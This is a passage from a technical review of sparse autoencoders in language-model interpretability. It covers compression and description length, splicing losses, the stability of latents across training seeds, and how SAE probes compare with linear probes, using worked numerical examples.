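Compressing activations, as well as reading compressed ones, requires the encoder too, which doubles these numbers. They are still small next to the billions of tokens in an SAE's training data. Storing the dictionary is an obstacle only for short texts, or when the dense alternative compresses so well that the SAE saves almost nothing per token.

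### The sparsest code is not the shortest

For a given reconstruction error, a lower L0 usually requires a wider dictionary, which makes each index longer. Ayonrinde and colleagues tested this trade-off by comparing SAEs with the same error on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. Narrow SAEs with many active latents learned small fragments of digits. Very wide and sparse ones learned latents that looked like whole digits from the training set. An SAE in between gave the shortest description, and its latents looked like pen strokes that several digits share. The test used one small dataset, and the researchers judged the latents by eye.

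Counting bits can also show when to give a combination of features its own latent. Suppose features A and B each appear in 20% of texts. An SAE can use two latents, one for each feature, or three latents, for "A only", "B only" and "both". If a latent is on in a fraction p of texts, an ideal code needs an average of −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits per text to record whether it is on.

| | A and B together in 4% of texts | A and B together in 18% of texts |
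|---|---|---|
| L0 with two latents | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| L0 with three latents | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Bits with two latents | 1.44 | 1.44 |
| Bits with three latents | 1.51 | 0.96 |

Using three latents gives a lower L0 in both cases, but a shorter description length only when A and B usually occur together. Choosing SAEs by description length would therefore prevent some needless splitting, but it requires another sweep.

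### Rate, distortion and mixed meanings

Rate–distortion theory concerns the smallest number of bits (the rate) that keeps the average error (the distortion) below a given level. It explains why principal component analysis (PCA) is a strong rival to sparse autoencoders. PCA rotates the axes to align with the directions in which the data vary most. If Gaussian data have a variance of 16 in one direction and 1 in the other, and we tolerate an error of 0.25 in each, the first direction needs ½ log₂(16/0.25) = 3 bits and the second needs 1. If the original two entries each have a variance of 8.5, coding them separately takes about 2.5 bits each, so PCA saves about one bit in total without relying on sparsity.

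SAE researchers often use L0 as the rate, so widening the dictionary doesn't raise the rate. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE could therefore reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active latent and reveal no structure. In practice, extra width reduces the error slowly. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2024 paper on text embeddings, found that with k fixed, the error falls in proportion to the width raised to a power between −0.12 and −0.18. Doubling the width cuts the error by only 8% to 12%, and halving the error takes 47 to over 300 times as many latents. Gao and colleagues' formula for GPT-4 also includes an error floor that no width removes, which is about 20% of the variance with 32 active latents.

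Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, add a third quantity, which measures how far latents mix different features:

P = average over latents of (1 − c²)

where c is the cosine similarity between a latent's direction and the closest true feature. P is 0 if every latent matches one feature. A latent halfway between two perpendicular features contributes 0.5.

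Requiring a lower P can never improve the best achievable rate or distortion, because an extra requirement can only rule SAEs out. The more informative result is that the size of the penalty depends on how often features occur together.

In the 18% case above, two perpendicular features, A and B, each have strength 1, and the SAE has two latents but can activate only one at a time. With one latent for A and one for B, it misses a feature whenever both are present, for an average squared error of 0.18. With one latent for "A and B" and one for A, it fails only when B is present alone, and the error is 0.02. Separate latents can match that only if both can be active at once, which raises L0 from 0.20 to 0.40. In the 4% case, separate latents have the lower error, 0.04 against 0.16.

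Mencattini and colleagues conclude that reducing polysemanticity without increasing rate or distortion requires changing the training data. This conclusion depends on their simplified model, which has perpendicular features and a narrow dictionary, and on measuring rate by L0, which leaves out the bits needed to encode the indices.

They then use the trade-off to audit SAEBench. If one SAE has more active latents (a higher L0) and a higher error than another, a good measure of polysemanticity should rate the first as less polysemantic. Automated interpretation reversed the expected order in 89% of such pairs of TopK SAEs, and sparse probing in 35%. However, the theorem describes the best SAE possible at each budget. A real SAE with more active latents and more error may be a worse SAE overall, so even a perfect measure could fail this test.

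### What splicing costs the host model

Squared error doesn't show whether the lost information mattered to the host model, so researchers also replace the model's activations with the reconstruction and measure how much the next-token loss rises.

A common way to report the result is the share of loss recovered. It compares the rise with the damage done by replacing the activation with zeros:

loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with SAE) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

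The "loss recovered" score compares splicing in an SAE's reconstruction with replacing the activations with zeros, which damages the model so much that even a poor SAE scores well. Gao and colleagues' SAE for GPT-4, with 16 million latents, recovered 98.2% of the loss. They preferred to measure how much training compute a language model would need to match the loss of GPT-4 with the SAE spliced in, which was 10% of GPT-4's. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) suggests that fully mapping a frontier model's concepts may take billions or trillions of latents.

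An example with invented numbers shows how both figures can be true. Suppose the loss is 2.00 with the original activations, 2.24 with the SAE's reconstruction in their place, and 14 with zeros in their place. The SAE has recovered 11.76/12, or 98%, of the loss. But language models improve slowly as training compute grows. If loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, a model with a loss of 2.24 would need only (2.00/2.24)²⁰, or about 10%, of the original's training compute.

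That figure is from June 2024 and covers one SAE at one layer. Later results also show losses that differ widely between models and layers. In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) spliced ready-made SAEs into three models and measured next-token loss and accuracy on HellaSwag, a test in which the model chooses the most plausible of four endings to a passage.

| Host model and layer | Loss in bits, original | Loss in bits, spliced | HellaSwag, original | HellaSwag, spliced |
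|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, layer 6 | 7.19 | 7.39 | 34% | 33% |
| Gemma-2B, layer 12 | 5.94 | 6.41 | 55% | 46% |
| Llama-3-8B, layer 30 | 5.29 | 6.21 | 63% | 58% |
| Llama-3-8B, layer 4 | 5.29 | 15.71 | 63% | 27% |

With SAE reconstructions spliced in at layer 4, the Llama model did little better on HellaSwag than guessing. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal followed the reconstructions through the later layers and found that errors introduced early grew sharply, while those introduced late started smaller and hardly grew. Part of the damage may come from their settings. They kept 64 latents active in every SAE, although the Llama SAEs were designed for 192. They also used passages of only 32 tokens and mixed the models' predictions with random guessing to keep the loss bounded, so these losses aren't comparable with ordinary ones.

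A drop in accuracy can also look smaller than it is if the score from guessing isn't subtracted. When Freeman and colleagues spliced in their SAE, accuracy at identifying the direction of a moving pattern fell from about 45% to just over 40%. Guessing would score 12.5%, so the model lost up to 15% of its advantage over chance, although they describe performance as preserved.

### Certifying the spliced model

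Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal's main aim was a certificate that shows when the spliced model preserves enough of the host's behaviour to stand in for it. They first run the SAE on a calibration set and record which latents become active. On new text, they then use

host's true loss ≤ spliced model's loss + average gap + Δη + sampling margin

The average gap is the mean absolute difference between the two models' losses. η is the share of new inputs that need a latent missing from the calibration set, and Δ is the largest difference in loss that such an input could cause. For layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, with 10,000 test passages, the terms are 6.206, 0.915, 0.049 and 0.748, which add up to about 7.92 bits. The certificate counts as informative if the total is below the loss from guessing uniformly among all tokens, which is 16.97 bits for this model.

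Layers 20, 24, 28 and 30 of Llama-3-8B passed. Layers 4, 8, 12 and 16 could not have passed with any amount of test data, because the first three terms alone exceeded 16.97. For layer 4, they added up to 26.3.

A pass is much less informative than a failure because uniform guessing is a weak baseline. Layer 20 passed although the spliced model's most likely next token matched the host's only 36% of the time, and even at layer 30 they matched only 67% of the time. The certificate can rule out an SAE that destroys the model's predictions, but drawing conclusions about the host from the spliced model requires looking directly at the gap and the agreement rate. Neither measures whether the latents are interpretable, which Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal leave out of their definition of faithfulness.

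### Compressing cached activations

Language models store a key vector and a value vector per attention head for each earlier token so that they don't have to recompute them. This KV cache takes up a lot of memory on long texts, and several teams have compressed it with sparse codes. *Lexico* (2024) stores each active dictionary entry as a 16-bit index and an 8-bit value. *CSR* (2024) reaches the equivalent of 1 bit per number by representing a vector of 128 numbers with four entries of 32 bits each.

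Both methods learn or build a dictionary, as an SAE does, but instead of a one-step encoder they use matching pursuit, which picks dictionary entries one at a time to reduce the remaining error. *FAD-KV* (2026) identifies two resulting drawbacks in Lexico: each step searches the whole dictionary, and the dictionary grows as it adapts to new text. The paper proposes searching a shortlist and replacing inactive entries.

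*LLM Inference in a Flash!* (2026) reports a fourfold reduction for Llama-3.1-8B with 16 entries per token and little loss of accuracy. Replacing matching pursuit with a simpler projection gave similar accuracy, which suggests that an encoder that needs less computation may be enough. But the fourfold figure doesn't count the dictionary, and quantising 16-bit numbers to 4 bits gives the same reduction without one. According to *SPECTRA* (2026), quantisation gets sharply worse only near 2 bits, so sparse codes could help most below that. SPECTRA's own method, which combines a PCA-like transform with more bits for the directions that vary most, is an alternative in that range.

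### Sparse embeddings for search

Search systems represent each document or image as a vector called an embedding and look for the stored vectors closest to the query's. Matryoshka training can save time because it trains the embedding model to put the most useful information first, so that users can cut the vector short. This requires retraining the whole model.

In *Beyond Matryoshka*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2025) train a TopK SAE on the embeddings of a frozen model, adding a loss term that pushes the codes of different items apart. Training on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, takes about half an hour on one GPU. They report that 4 to 16 active latents can preserve the performance of a 2,048-number embedding, while Matryoshka embeddings cut that short lose more than 10%.

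Wen and colleagues compare methods by the number of active dimensions, which tracks search time but not storage. A sparse code must also store the index of each active latent, which takes 14 bits when there are 16,384 latents. At 8 bits per value, 32 active latents take 32 × 22 = 704 bits, while a dense vector of 32 numbers takes 256. The sparse code therefore saves space only if it needs far fewer active numbers for the same accuracy. Wen and colleagues suggest that a Matryoshka embedding may need around 256 numbers to match their sparse code. If 16 latents are enough for that accuracy, the sparse code takes 352 bits and the Matryoshka embedding takes 2,048, nearly six times as many.

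*CSRv2* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses only two active latents and reports accuracy on a par with a 32-number Matryoshka embedding. At the same precision and dictionary width, the two latents take 44 bits and the Matryoshka embedding takes 256. Training directly with k = 2 left about 90% of latents dead. Starting at k = 64 and gradually lowering it helps reduce that share to about 20%. The best version also needs labelled data and retrains the embedding model itself, so it gives up the low-compute training that made the SAE attractive.

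*The Future is Sparse* (2025) describes an SAE deployed at Recombee, a recommendation company, where it led to more clicks than a leading Matryoshka-based method and didn't require retraining the original encoder. Search is the most promising use of SAEs as compressors, and it doesn't require the latents to be interpretable.

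## Whether retraining finds the same features

Someone who uses an SAE to list what a model represents needs retraining to produce much the same list. Compressing activations only requires latents that reconstruct them well. Training starts from random weights determined by a number called the seed, so researchers test whether the list is stable by retraining the SAE with a different seed and the same data and settings.

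A latent's stability is the probability that an SAE trained with another seed contains a matching latent. If a researcher trains N such SAEs and X of them contain a match, the estimated stability is X/N.

Stability across retraining is different from firing consistently on similar text. Huang and colleagues' paraphrase test measured consistency by checking, without retraining, whether a latent in a finished SAE stayed active when the wording changed. Stability also doesn't show that a latent is true of the host model, because a fault caused by the loss can appear in every run. In the earlier example of animals and dogs, an "animal" latent that is off for dogs makes the code sparser whatever the seed, so every SAE may learn it. And a latent that appears in only one run may still correspond to something the model uses.

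### A small example

Suppose that French, recipes, legal prose and official letters are four perpendicular directions in a host model. Two SAEs, A and B, have three latents each, all with decoder directions of length one. SAE A has latents for French, for French recipes (0.8 × French + 0.6 × recipes) and for legal prose. SAE B has latents for French, for recipes and for official documents (0.8 × legal prose + 0.6 × official letters). The cosine similarities between the two dictionaries are:

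| | B: French | B: recipes | B: official documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: French | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| A: French recipes | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 |
| A: legal prose | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |

One way to count matches is to take the best match for each latent in A, even if two latents choose the same partner. "French" and "French recipes" then both match B's French latent. One-to-one matching instead gives every latent a different partner. The Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing with the highest total similarity, which here matches "French recipes" with "recipes" and gives 1.00 + 0.60 + 0.80 = 2.40. The share of A's latents that reappear in B depends on both the pairing and the threshold:

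| Threshold | Best match | One-to-one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 0.7 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| 0.9 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

*Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) proposes averaging the similarities after one-to-one matching, which avoids choosing a threshold. It reports that TopK SAEs can reach an average of 0.80 on language-model activations. The average in the example is also 0.80, although one latent in three has no match at the 0.7 threshold, so an average of 0.80 doesn't mean that 80% of the latents reappear.

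Most studies count two latents as a match if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7. In GPT-2's 768 dimensions, even the closest of 16,384 random directions would typically have a similarity of only about 0.15 with a given latent, so chance matches are practically impossible. But a similarity of 0.7 still allows an angle of about 46 degrees, so matched latents can differ in meaning.

In large dictionaries, the choice between best match and one-to-one matching matters less than it does in the example. Requiring the encoder directions to match as well can matter far more. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, compared SAEs trained on images of handwritten digits. In one set-up, 48% of the latents reappeared by best decoder match, but only 1.7% did when one-to-one matching had to give the same partner for both the encoder and the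 decoder.

### How many latents reappear

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used this stricter rule with a threshold of 0.7. They trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on an MLP sublayer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. The two SAEs shared only 42% of their latents. SAEs with about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

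Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine SAEs for the Pythia sublayer, about 35% of a typical SAE's latents still had no match in any of the other eight. Some of these latents had clear meanings. One became active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well (0.865 out of 1). The latent paired with it in another SAE had a similarity of only 0.10.

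Overlap fell when Paulo and Belrose made the SAEs wider or increased the number of active latents, and rose when they trained them for longer. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs. These results help explain why earlier studies of GPT-2, which used narrower ReLU SAEs, found over 90% of latents in common.

### The search for canonical units

Changing an SAE's width also changes which latents it learns. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether SAEs find canonical units, meaning a set that is unique, complete and atomic, where an atomic unit has no smaller meaningful parts.

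One way to test whether an SAE is complete is to add a latent from a wider SAE to it. If the reconstruction error falls, the new latent carries information that the narrower SAE lacked. If the error rises, the narrower SAE already had that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. In a comparison of SAEs for GPT-2 Small with 768 and 1,536 latents, 657 latents in the wider SAE had no close match in the narrower one. One of these was active on the phrase "make sure". The narrower SAE's error was 3.29 when this latent was active and 2.70 when it wasn't. That difference was twice as large as the wider SAE's.

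To test whether latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a small "meta-SAE" to reconstruct the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents. (Levinson's penalty for blended latents uses the same idea.) The meta-SAE broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, German, and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, versus 20% for guessing.

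These tests are stronger evidence against the SAEs that Leask and colleagues examined than against the existence of canonical units. Even if a narrow SAE misses some features, a wider one could still be complete. The meta-SAE also explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so the parts it found account for only some of what a latent represents. Leask and colleagues say they are uncertain whether canonical units exist. But Paulo and Belrose's results make it hard to claim that current SAEs find them, because two SAEs with the same width and training data learned different sets of features.

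### Different latents in similar subspaces

Comparing two SAEs shows only whether a latent in one has a match in the other. To estimate each latent's probability of reappearing, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and 64 active per token. They counted a latent as reappearing in another run if its best decoder match there had a similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a latent reappeared in 75% of the other runs. They call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. About 52% of the latents were stable and 10% were unstable. Repeating the analysis with one-to-one matching gave a set of matched latents that overlapped 98% with the original set.

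Unstable latents contributed little to reconstruction. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. To allow for this difference, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones. Removing the unstable latents still changed the reconstruction and the host model's next-token loss much less than removing the stable ones. Unstable latents also tended to respond to spelling. Their automated descriptions mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable latents.

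Yet the unstable latents were far from random. Each run seems to divide the same region of activation space differently. For example, suppose one SAE has three latents along the axes of a three-dimensional space, and another has latents along (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. The second set is also perpendicular and spans the same space, but none of its latents has a similarity above 0.67 with any axis. A threshold of 0.7 would therefore count no latent as reappearing.

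Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. The main directions of the unstable latents from one run accounted for the unstable latents from another run almost as well as for those from the first. The researchers also built artificial data with 100 features in 32 dimensions, and confined 20 of the features to a single plane. The other 80 reappeared in nearly every run, while the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

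The real subspaces are much larger than a plane. By a measure called effective rank, the unstable latents in GPT-2 fill about 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, so we learn little about a latent's meaning from knowing that it lies in this subspace. Gerasimov and colleagues also acknowledge that rotation may not explain every unstable latent.

They then compared SAE designs on the same layer:

| Design | Active latents | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
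|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| TopK with Balagansky and colleagues' nested loss | 64 | 0.876 | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2% | 3.8% |

The ReLU SAE is by far the most stable but has the lowest explained variance. JumpReLU reconstructs as well as the best TopK SAE with a third as many unstable latents, though it uses more active latents per token. These stability results aren't a reliable guide to which SAE finds the true features. In Korznikov and colleagues' test with known features, TopK recovered far more of them than JumpReLU, although that test used different data and settings.

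Stability can distinguish a trained model from a randomly initialised one, a test that automated interpretation fails. Heap and colleagues showed that latents from a randomly initialised model can get good interpretability scores. Gerasimov and colleagues later trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2 and found that the share of stable latents fell sharply, although many still had plausible descriptions. Much of the stability on the trained model must therefore come from what the model learned.

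### More training data

Longer training reduces the share of unstable latents, but only up to a point. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main set-up, the share levelled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion tokens.

An SAE can also perform well long before its latents settle. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million activations from Gemma-2-2B and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. By 25 million, reconstruction was usually close to the reference, and so were several SAEBench scores. But under the strict rule, only 2% of a BatchTopK SAE's latents matched the reference at 5 million, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. For a ReLU SAE, the share rose from 28% to 47% over the same range.

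These comparisons are between SAEs trained on different amounts of data, so they don't show how well two seeds would agree on the same amount. The shares may also be too high, because the two runs seem to have started from the same random weights. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give as examples, the latent has the same index number in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely by chance among thousands of latents.

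Ghosh and colleagues also prove that runs converge on the same latents as the amount of data grows, if the loss has only one best solution (ignoring the order of the latents) and training finds it. When several sets of latents fit equally well, as in the rotation example, more data doesn't favor any of them.

### Predicting stability from a single run

Training extra SAEs to measure stability takes a lot of compute. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether statistics from a single run could predict stability instead. They trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents on Pythia-70M, using three seeds, and labelled a latent stable if both other runs contained a match and unstable if neither did. A simple classifier predicted the label from six statistics, such as how often the latent is active and how much removing it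 increases the reconstruction error.

The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.869, meaning that it scored a random stable latent higher than a random unstable one 87% of the time. Guessing would give 0.5, and frequency alone gave 0.610. The best single statistic was neighbour crowding, which gave 0.816. It is the average similarity between a latent's decoder direction and those of its ten closest neighbours in the same SAE.

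Lim and colleagues found that latents in crowded regions were more stable, although they had expected crowding to leave more room for rotation. A latent in a crowded region could easily match a neighbour of its true counterpart, so they checked whether matched latents were active at the same times. The median correlation was 0.90, while the next-best match had a correlation of at most 0.03, so the matches were real.

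The classifier also worked on larger Pythia models, with an AUROC of 0.846 on Pythia-160M and 0.819 on Pythia-410M. On GPT-2 Small it scored 0.414, worse than guessing, but this rose to 0.772 when Lim and colleagues rescaled the statistics for that model.

Someone still has to train autoencoders with several seeds once to obtain the labels. The task is also easier than sorting a whole dictionary, because Lim and colleagues left out latents that matched in only one of the two other runs. Every run used the data in the same order, which probably increases the number of latents that match across seeds.

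### Remedies and their costs

Aligned training links the encoder to the decoder. In ordinary training, a latent's encoder row w and decoder direction d can drift apart until they are nearly perpendicular. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, force their inner product to be 1 by training a free vector a and computing

w = a + [(1 − a·d)/‖d‖²] d

For example, with d = (1, 0) and a = (0.4, 0.5), the correction adds 0.6 × d, and w becomes (1, 0.5). The method adds no settings. In most of Brzozowski and Chung's comparisons, it reduced dead latents to almost none and improved reconstruction. On Gemma-2-2B, it raised the average best-match similarity between two seeds throughout training. Part of this gain may come from fewer dead latents, since a latent that stops learning early stays near its random starting direction and is unlikely to match. Brzozowski and Chung report the average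 similarity, not the share of latents that match.

Weight regularisation penalises large weights. On Pythia-70M, Jedryszek and Crook found that a squared penalty raised the share of live latents in common between seeds from under 2% to about 35% and roughly doubled their success at steering. But it also killed about 90% of the latents, leaving roughly 1,700 out of 16,384. The number in common therefore rose much less than the percentage suggests, from at most about 330 (2% of 16,384) to about 600 (35% of 1,700). Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 latents would learn mostly the same ones, but they didn't train one.

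Jedryszek and Crook's starting figure of under 2% is also far below the 64% of latents that Lim and colleagues found to be stable at the same layer of the same model, with k = 64. Lim's team used half the width and matched only the decoder directions, but Jedryszek and Crook's figure was still below 10% when they did the same. The length of training may explain much of the gap, because Lim's latents were far less stable early in training. Stability figures from different papers aren't comparable unless the set-ups are very similar.

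Archetypal SAEs, introduced in 2025, build each decoder direction from averages of points in the data. This was supposed to anchor the latents and so make them stable. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) argues that the stability comes from the starting point instead. Every run begins from the same cluster centres, which the k-means algorithm finds by grouping similar activations. The paper gave an ordinary TopK SAE the same start and measured the disagreement between runs, where lower is better:

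| SAE | Image model | Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.433 | 0.200 |
| Archetypal | 0.243 | 0.170 |
| Archetypal without its constraint | 0.068 | 0.112 |
| TopK, k-means start | 0.068 | 0.112 |

The archetypal constraint made the runs agree less and worsened reconstruction. On Pythia-160M, the SAE explained 75.8% of the variance with the constraint and 91.4% without it. Brzozowski and Chung describe this study as their own concurrent work, so they have a competing method, but the ordinary TopK SAE is a strong control.

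Whether it is fair to give training runs a shared start depends on the purpose. Two runs that begin from identical weights and see identical data will agree perfectly, so their agreement is not evidence about the host model. A k-means start is more useful, because another laboratory could follow the same procedure and get similar latents, but it can't show that training from different starting points would also produce similar latents. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's team that all the Gemma Scope SAEs used one seed, so similarities between latents on different layers may partly reflect a shared start.

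Gerasimov and colleagues also tried pooling latents from several runs. They removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 latents most likely to reappear, and briefly trained the resulting SAE. Its explained variance was close to that of an ordinary SAE, but the method requires training all the source SAEs. If each took 12 GPU-hours, as in Korznikov and colleagues' work, a pool of ten would take 120.

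### When instability matters

Instability is most damaging when researchers use an SAE to catalogue what a model represents. If an auditor finds no latents related to deception in one SAE, training another with a different seed might still produce such a latent. Song and colleagues add that researchers can't easily build on one another's findings if each team's latents are different.

Gerasimov and colleagues showed that unstable latents have little effect on average over all text, which a defender can cite as reassurance about common behaviour. But unstable latents tend to be rare, and rare latents hardly affect such averages, so the result is less reassuring to an auditor, who may be looking for something rare.

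Differences between training runs matter less when a latent is used as a detector. If a latent accurately identifies legal prose in new labelled texts, its accuracy doesn't depend on whether another seed would have learned it. The user can save the latent's weights and keep using them. Anyone who retrains the SAE must choose a latent and test it again, which adds to the ongoing work but doesn't undermine earlier results.

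Circuits are closer to catalogues, because they explain a computation by naming its parts. An attribution graph, a common way to draw a circuit, shows the estimated effect of each latent in one layer on each latent in a later layer. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, tested whether these graphs carry over from one seed to another. Li trained TopK SAEs on two neighbouring layers of Pythia-70M with six seeds, then tried to rebuild one seed's graph from another's. A perfect copy would score 1, and a graph with no connections would score 0.

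| Part of the graph to rebuild | Method | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All latents | One-to-one matching | 0.22 |
| All latents | Combinations of a few latents | 0.57 |
| Active latents only | Combinations, using all the other seed's latents | 0.85 |
| Active latents only | Combinations, using only the other seed's active latents | 0.47 |

The low score for one-to-one matching means a connection between two latents often has no direct equivalent in another seed. The higher scores for combinations fit the finding that subspaces reappear even when individual latents don't. Only 20% of decoder directions could be rebuilt from a single latent in the other SAE.

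The drop from 0.85 to 0.47 has a different cause. Researchers normally draw only the active latents, so with k = 32, the latent with the 33rd-highest score is left out even if it nearly made the cutoff. When Li restored the 10% of inactive latents closest to the cutoff, 73% of the drop disappeared. Using the same initial weights helped little. When two runs shared them but had a different data order, the drop was still 0.34, compared with 0.38.

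The cutoff also causes problems within a single run. In five public pairs of TopK SAEs, switching off one latent changed which latents were active in the next layer 74% to 89% of the time. An ordinary attribution graph doesn't capture this because it keeps the set of active latents fixed. On one Pythia-70M pair, the graph's typical error in predicting the next layer's latent activations was 74% of the size of the true change. Choosing the top latents again after each predicted change cut the error to 12%. For a pair of ReLU SAEs, which have no such cutoff, the ordinary graph's error was 7.5%.

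But the corrected graph, which predicted the latents better, predicted the model's behavior worse. Li tested both graphs on whether Pythia-70M prefers the verb form that agrees with the subject. The corrected graph had an average error of 0.285, compared with 0.146 for the ordinary graph and 0.237 for predicting no change. When latents cross the cutoff, the SAE's reconstruction error also changes and cancels much of their effect, so many of the switches on the graph have little effect on the host model. Li's seed comparison covers only one small model and one SAE design, but it gives researchers a reason to redraw a circuit with a second seed before claiming that particular latents are its parts.

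## Detecting known concepts

Researchers can use an SAE to detect a concept by picking out the latents that track it and checking whether they are active on new text. The obvious alternative is a linear probe.

The task starts with labelled examples, such as messages marked as spam or not spam. A classifier then has to decide whether the concept is present in new messages. Both kinds of probe usually do this by logistic regression:

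p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·u + b)))

Here p is the estimated probability that the concept is present, and the weights w and offset b are learned. The input u is the activation x in a plain linear probe and a selection of latents from the code z in an SAE probe. Most of the studies below report AUROC, shortened to AUC.

### Why a sparse code might help

An SAE probe has fewer weights to fit than a plain probe. An activation in Gemma-2-9B has 3,584 numbers, so with 20 labelled texts a plain probe can almost always fit the labels perfectly, even if the labels are random. Penalising large weights reduces this overfitting but doesn't remove it. A probe on 16 latents learns only 16 weights and a bias. But choosing those 16 latents from many thousands uses the same labels, so the SAE probe can still overfit.

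The second advantage is that each weight belongs to a latent with a description. For example, a spam detector might put most of its weight on a latent for prize offers, and its user can understand and check that choice.

A linear probe on the activation is the baseline for an SAE probe because the SAE computes its code from that activation. The code can't contain any information about the concept that the activation lacks, and it usually loses some. An SAE probe can outperform the baseline only if the code makes the information easier to learn from the available examples.

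That is possible, because linear probes have limits too. In the earlier example of three features 120 degrees apart, no linear rule could recover every feature's strength exactly. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues that linear probes and SAEs both fail when features appear in new combinations.

### A test on 113 datasets

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared the two kinds of probe on 113 yes-or-no tasks. These ranged from easy ones, such as detecting the phrase "living room", to hard ones, such as deciding whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence follows logically from another. The probes used the activation of each text's last token at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B.

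To build an SAE probe, the researchers selected 16 or 128 latents from a Gemma Scope SAE using the method from SAEBench's sparse probing test, then fitted a logistic regression with an L1 penalty to them. They used SAEs with about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million latents.

There were five baselines, all working on the plain activations:

- logistic regression;
- logistic regression after PCA;
- nearest neighbours, which copies the labels of the most similar training examples;
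- XGBoost, which combines many decision trees;
- a small neural network.

Each baseline got ten attempts at its settings. Kantamneni and colleagues then asked whether someone who already had these five methods would gain from adding SAE probes. For each task, they chose the method with the highest AUC on validation data and recorded its AUC on separate test data. They did this with and without SAE probes in the toolkit:

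gain = test AUC of the method chosen with SAE probes available − test AUC of the method chosen without them

The gain can be negative. Suppose logistic regression scores 0.90 on the validation data and 0.91 on the test data, while an SAE probe scores 0.92 and 0.89. The user would choose the SAE probe for its higher validation score and lose 0.02 on the test data.

This procedure needs validation data that resemble the test data. They don't match when labels are wrong or the kind of text changes, so the researchers compared a single SAE probe with logistic regression in those two conditions.

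| Condition | What varied | Comparison | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ample, balanced data | up to 1,024 training examples | toolkit | slight loss from adding SAE probes |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | toolkit | no meaningful gain |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | toolkit | no meaningful gain |
| Label noise | 0% to 50% of training labels flipped | one SAE probe | worse than logistic regression |
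| Covariate shift | test texts altered in 8 tasks | one SAE probe | worse than logistic regression |

The procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks when data was ample, and for up to 40 in the harder conditions. SAE probes again brought no improvement on Llama-3.1-8B, where the researchers repeated every condition except covariate shift.

The altered texts included translations and changes to how names were written. In one task, the training sentences were in English and the test sentences in French. The best latent for "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English but only 0.64 on French, because it wasn't active on the French phrase.

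Some of Kantamneni and colleagues' design choices favoured the baselines, and others favoured SAE probes. They chose layer 20 because the baselines did best there, but a concept might have a cleaner latent at another layer. They also used test scores to decide which SAEs and how many latents to use, and they broke ties in favour of SAE probes. With only a few training examples, most methods had perfect validation scores, so the tie-break usually selected an SAE probe. The result for very scarce data therefore suggests that SAE probes roughly matched the baselines, which is less than their supporters had hoped for.

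### How early wins disappeared

In 2024, a team at Anthropic reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on one synthetic dataset about biological weapons. Their probe used max-pooling, which takes each latent's highest value across all tokens. When Kantamneni and colleagues used max-pooling on a random sample of their tasks, the share of tasks where SAE probes beat a plain probe rose from 2.2% to 19.6%.

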